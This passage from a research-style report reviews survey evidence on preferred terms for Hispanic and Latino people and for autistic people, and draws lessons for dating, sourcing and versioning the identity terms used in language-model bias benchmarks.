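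The newer words have much more support among LGBTQ+ people. *Preferred Panethnic Terms Among Latina/o and Hispanic Sexual and Gender Minority People* (Ceja, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 517 members of the PRIDE Study, a long-running online health study of LGBTQ+ adults in the United States. Each participant chose the one term that best described them. The table compares their answers with Pew's 2023 results, though Pew asked for a term for the group rather than for the respondent.

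| Term | All Hispanic adults (Pew) | LGBTQ+ sample (517) | Cisgender members of the sample (268) | Nonbinary members of the sample (127) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 52% | 24% | 28% | 16% |
| Latina or Latino | 29% | 30% | 38% | 8% |
| Latinx | 2% | 17% | 10% | 31% |
| Latine | 1% | 9% | 2% | 27% |
| Another term or no preference | 15% | 20% | 22% | 19% |

Of the 127 nonbinary participants, 73 (57%) chose "Latinx" or "Latine". A benchmark that included only "Hispanic" and "Latino" would leave out the words most of them use for themselves. The other 43% chose something else, and one nonbinary participant of Cuban descent called "Latinx" "extremely insulting and disrespectful to the Spanish language".

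The sample probably overstates support for "Latinx" among LGBTQ+ Latinos in general. Participants had to answer in English, and 88% were born in the United States. In Pew's survey, 62% of people who mainly spoke English had heard of "Latinx", compared with 17% of those who mainly spoke Spanish.

Some participants also changed words depending on who was listening, so a single label can't record all their preferences. One agender person used "Latino" and "Latina" around Latinos who were not LGBTQ+, but preferred "Latinx" in private or among trans people and their allies.

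The public health researcher Carlos Rodriguez-Diaz wrote an invited commentary on the study, which Boston University's *Hispanic, Latino/a, Latinx, and Latine* summarises. Rodriguez-Diaz was not surprised by the lack of consensus, and recommended asking people several questions about their identity and explaining new labels or asking about them. This is another reason for a benchmark to test several terms, especially since "Latine" and "Latino" ranked at opposite ends of one model's results in *ROBBIE*.

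### "Autistic person" and "person with autism"

Autistic people and professionals have differed more sharply in their preferences. For *Preferences for identity-first versus person-first language in a US sample*, Taboas, Doepke and Zimmerman surveyed 299 autistic adults and found that 87% preferred identity-first wording for themselves and 13% person-first. The 207 professionals surveyed were more likely to use and choose person-first terms. The CDC's *Communicating With and About People with Disabilities* also calls people-first language "the best place to start", but advises readers who are unsure to ask the person.

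Research wording seems to depend on who runs the project. *A comprehensive mapping review of participatory autism research over a 22-year period* examined 382 studies and found identity-first wording in 54% of them. The share was 80% when researchers and community members produced the work together, and 100% when the community controlled it. When researchers only informed the community, 84% of studies used person-first wording. These figures don't prove that community members changed the wording, because researchers who share control may have already preferred identity-first terms.

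Results from other countries and other survey questions differ widely.

| Survey | Autistic respondents | Question | Identity-first | Person-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboas and colleagues, United States | 299 | Preferred wording for oneself | 87% | 13% |
| Keating, Hickman and colleagues (2022), in *Autism‐related language preferences of English‐speaking individuals across the globe* | 654 | Every term they would be happy to use | 79.5% ("autistic person") | 23.9% |
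| Buijsman, Begeer and Scheeren (2022), in *‘Autistic person’ or ‘person with autism’?*, Netherlands | 1,026 | One favourite term | 22.7% | 68.3% |

Buijsman and colleagues had expected Dutch adults to prefer identity-first wording too, but they did not, possibly because people use the Dutch noun "autist" as an insult. That cannot be the whole explanation, because 16.9% of respondents chose its plural, "autisten", while only 5.8% chose the Dutch for "autistic people".

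Some of the gap between countries may come from how the surveys recruited participants rather than from language or culture. Earlier surveys in Britain and Australia recruited partly through social media and online forums, which may attract activists who favour identity-first wording. The Dutch respondents belonged to a national autism register, which many had joined years before for other reasons.

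*Preferences for Identity-First and Person-First Language* (Schuck, Chetcuti and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 19 surveys with 6,350 participants, finds no consensus. Of the 14 surveys that measured which wording people preferred, 10 found more support for identity-first terms, but the share of participants who preferred person-first terms in those 10 ranged from 4% to 39%. Two of the surveys that found more support for person-first terms were in Dutch.

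All 19 surveys took place online and probably included few people with intellectual disabilities. This is a serious gap because person-first wording came out of the 1970s self-advocacy movement of people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, according to *Exploring an e-learning community’s response to the language and terminology use*. In the Dutch survey, only 27 of the 1,019 adults who gave an IQ level reported one of 85 or below, and adults who reported higher levels were more likely to prefer identity-first terms. If the same pattern holds elsewhere, existing surveys overstate support for identity-first wording among autistic people as a whole.

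The most preferred term can even depend on how researchers combine the answers. In an Australian survey of 198 autistic adults, 38% preferred "autistic" and 25% preferred "person on the autism spectrum", as Buijsman and colleagues report. But *"It Defines Who I Am" or "It's Something I Have"* (2023), the paper on that survey, names "person on the autism spectrum" as the most preferred term overall, based on average rank. An invented example with ten people shows how this can happen:

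| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | autistic | person on the spectrum | person with autism |
| 3 | person on the spectrum | person with autism | autistic |
| 3 | person with autism | person on the spectrum | autistic |

"Autistic" has the most first choices, but its average rank is 2.2, the worst of the three. "Person on the spectrum" has the best average rank, 1.7, because nobody puts it last. Counting first choices finds the term with the largest number of enthusiastic supporters, while average rank favours one that few people strongly dislike. A benchmark designer who wants to avoid offence has a good reason to use average rank.

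Benchmark designers should not use results for autism to choose the wording for other disabilities, and they should be careful with surveys that pool several countries. For *Should I Say “Disabled People” or “People with Disabilities”?*, Sharif, McCall and Bolante surveyed 519 disabled people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. Because 366 of them were American, the combined figure mostly reflects American preferences, so the separate results for each country are more useful to a designer.

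### Changes over time and between languages

A word can become better known without becoming more popular. Between 2019 and 2023, the share of Hispanic adults who had heard of "Latinx" rose from 23% to 47%, but the share who had used it for themselves barely changed, from 3% to 4%. Opposition among those who knew the word rose from 65% to 75%. Yet *Navigating Terminology in Latino Research* (2025) found that "Latinx" and "Latine" became more common in the titles and abstracts of medical research articles over the last decade. A corpus with many academic papers could therefore make these words seem more widely accepted than they are.

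Other preferences are stable. "Hispanic" became the dominant term in US government documents in the 1970s, and Pew's surveys have found it preferred over "Latino" since Pew began asking in the early 2000s. A benchmark does not need to replace a word just because the word is old.

*Applying the Principles of Universal Design to Make Astronomy More Accessible* (2025) advises against "handicapped" altogether because it is outdated. It says that many disabled people have reclaimed "crippled", but that non-disabled people should not use it. A status label for a reclaimed word has to specify the speaker, because "I am crippled" and "My neighbour is crippled" may need different labels.

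Translation creates a similar problem. The *Oxford English Dictionary* includes "Latinx", but the dictionary of the Real Academia Española, which many regard as the authority on Spanish, does not. The linguists who translated the descriptors for Costa-jussà and colleagues were told to consult dictionaries, so they could reach different conclusions about such a word in English and Spanish. The Dutch autism results are another reason not to copy a label based on American surveys into a Dutch benchmark without asking Dutch speakers.

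### Dates, sources and versions

*Hatevolution* (2025) provides evidence that hate speech benchmarks become unreliable if they stay fixed while language changes. It also cites earlier work showing that updates to Perspective, a classifier used to score output, made its scores unreliable over time. Researchers therefore need to record the versions of both the word list and the classifier.

Work on museum and library data offers a model for naming the sources of judgements about words. *How Contentious Terms About People and Cultures are Used* (Nesterov, Hollink and van Ossenbruggen, 2023) starts from 75 English and 82 Dutch terms that cultural heritage professionals had identified as contentious. Each term is linked to the professionals' explanation and advice, which may include alternatives, so readers can see who objected to a word and why. These judgements come from professionals, however,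 and not necessarily from the people the words describe.

Nesterov and colleagues searched four large databases, including Wikidata and WordNet, and found that contentious terms were common, while warnings about them were rare and inconsistent. Some of the terms appeared as a "preferred label". In such databases, this means the main name on display and doesn't indicate community preference.

A benchmark could keep a short record for each term instead of a one-word label:

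| Term and population | Evidence | Date of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Hispanic", Hispanic adults in the US | 54% prefer it for the group (Pew Research Center) | October 2025 |
| "Latinx", Hispanic adults in the US who know the word | 75% oppose its use for the group (Noe-Bustamante and colleagues) | November 2023 |
| "Latinx", nonbinary people in an LGBTQ+ sample | 31% choose it for themselves (Ceja and colleagues) | 2021–2022 |
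| "Autistic person", English speakers in 30 countries | 79.5% are happy to use it (Keating and colleagues) | April–October 2021 |
| "People with autism" (in Dutch), autistic adults in the Netherlands | 60% choose it from a list (Buijsman and colleagues) | 2019 |

A community's stated preference should be dated to when people answered, not when the paper came out. Ceja and colleagues published in 2026, but their participants had answered four or five years earlier.

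When a preference changes, designers should keep the old term and add a new entry to its record. Deleting the term would make earlier results impossible to reproduce. If designers change the list, they should give it a new version number and run at least one model on both versions. Otherwise, readers could not tell whether a better score came from a better model or easier words.

The record should also include who reviewed the labels. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (2025) examined 30 popular benchmark papers and found little information about who had created the datasets. Those benchmarks test question answering and reading comprehension, not bias. The omission would matter more in a bias benchmark, because readers need to know whose judgement a label represents.

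### Have "living" benchmarks been updated?

HolisticBias, which its developers presented as a living dataset, has changed since its release in 2022. In 2023, Esiobu and colleagues used a later version of the English list, and Costa-jussà and colleagues translated part of it. These updates added terms and languages, which is different from asking members of each group whether they still accept the existing words. It is unclear whether anyone has systematically reviewed the status labels since then, so researchers who use them should treat them as judgements from the early 2020s.

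The Dutch version of WinoQueer comes closer to a repeated review, because a new group of LGBTQ+ people judged the original stereotypes. But a different team ran this review in another country, so it did not update the English benchmark. Beuk and Spanakis also kept all nine of WinoQueer's identity labels. They checked the translations, but Dutch speakers might still not choose a correctly translated word for themselves.
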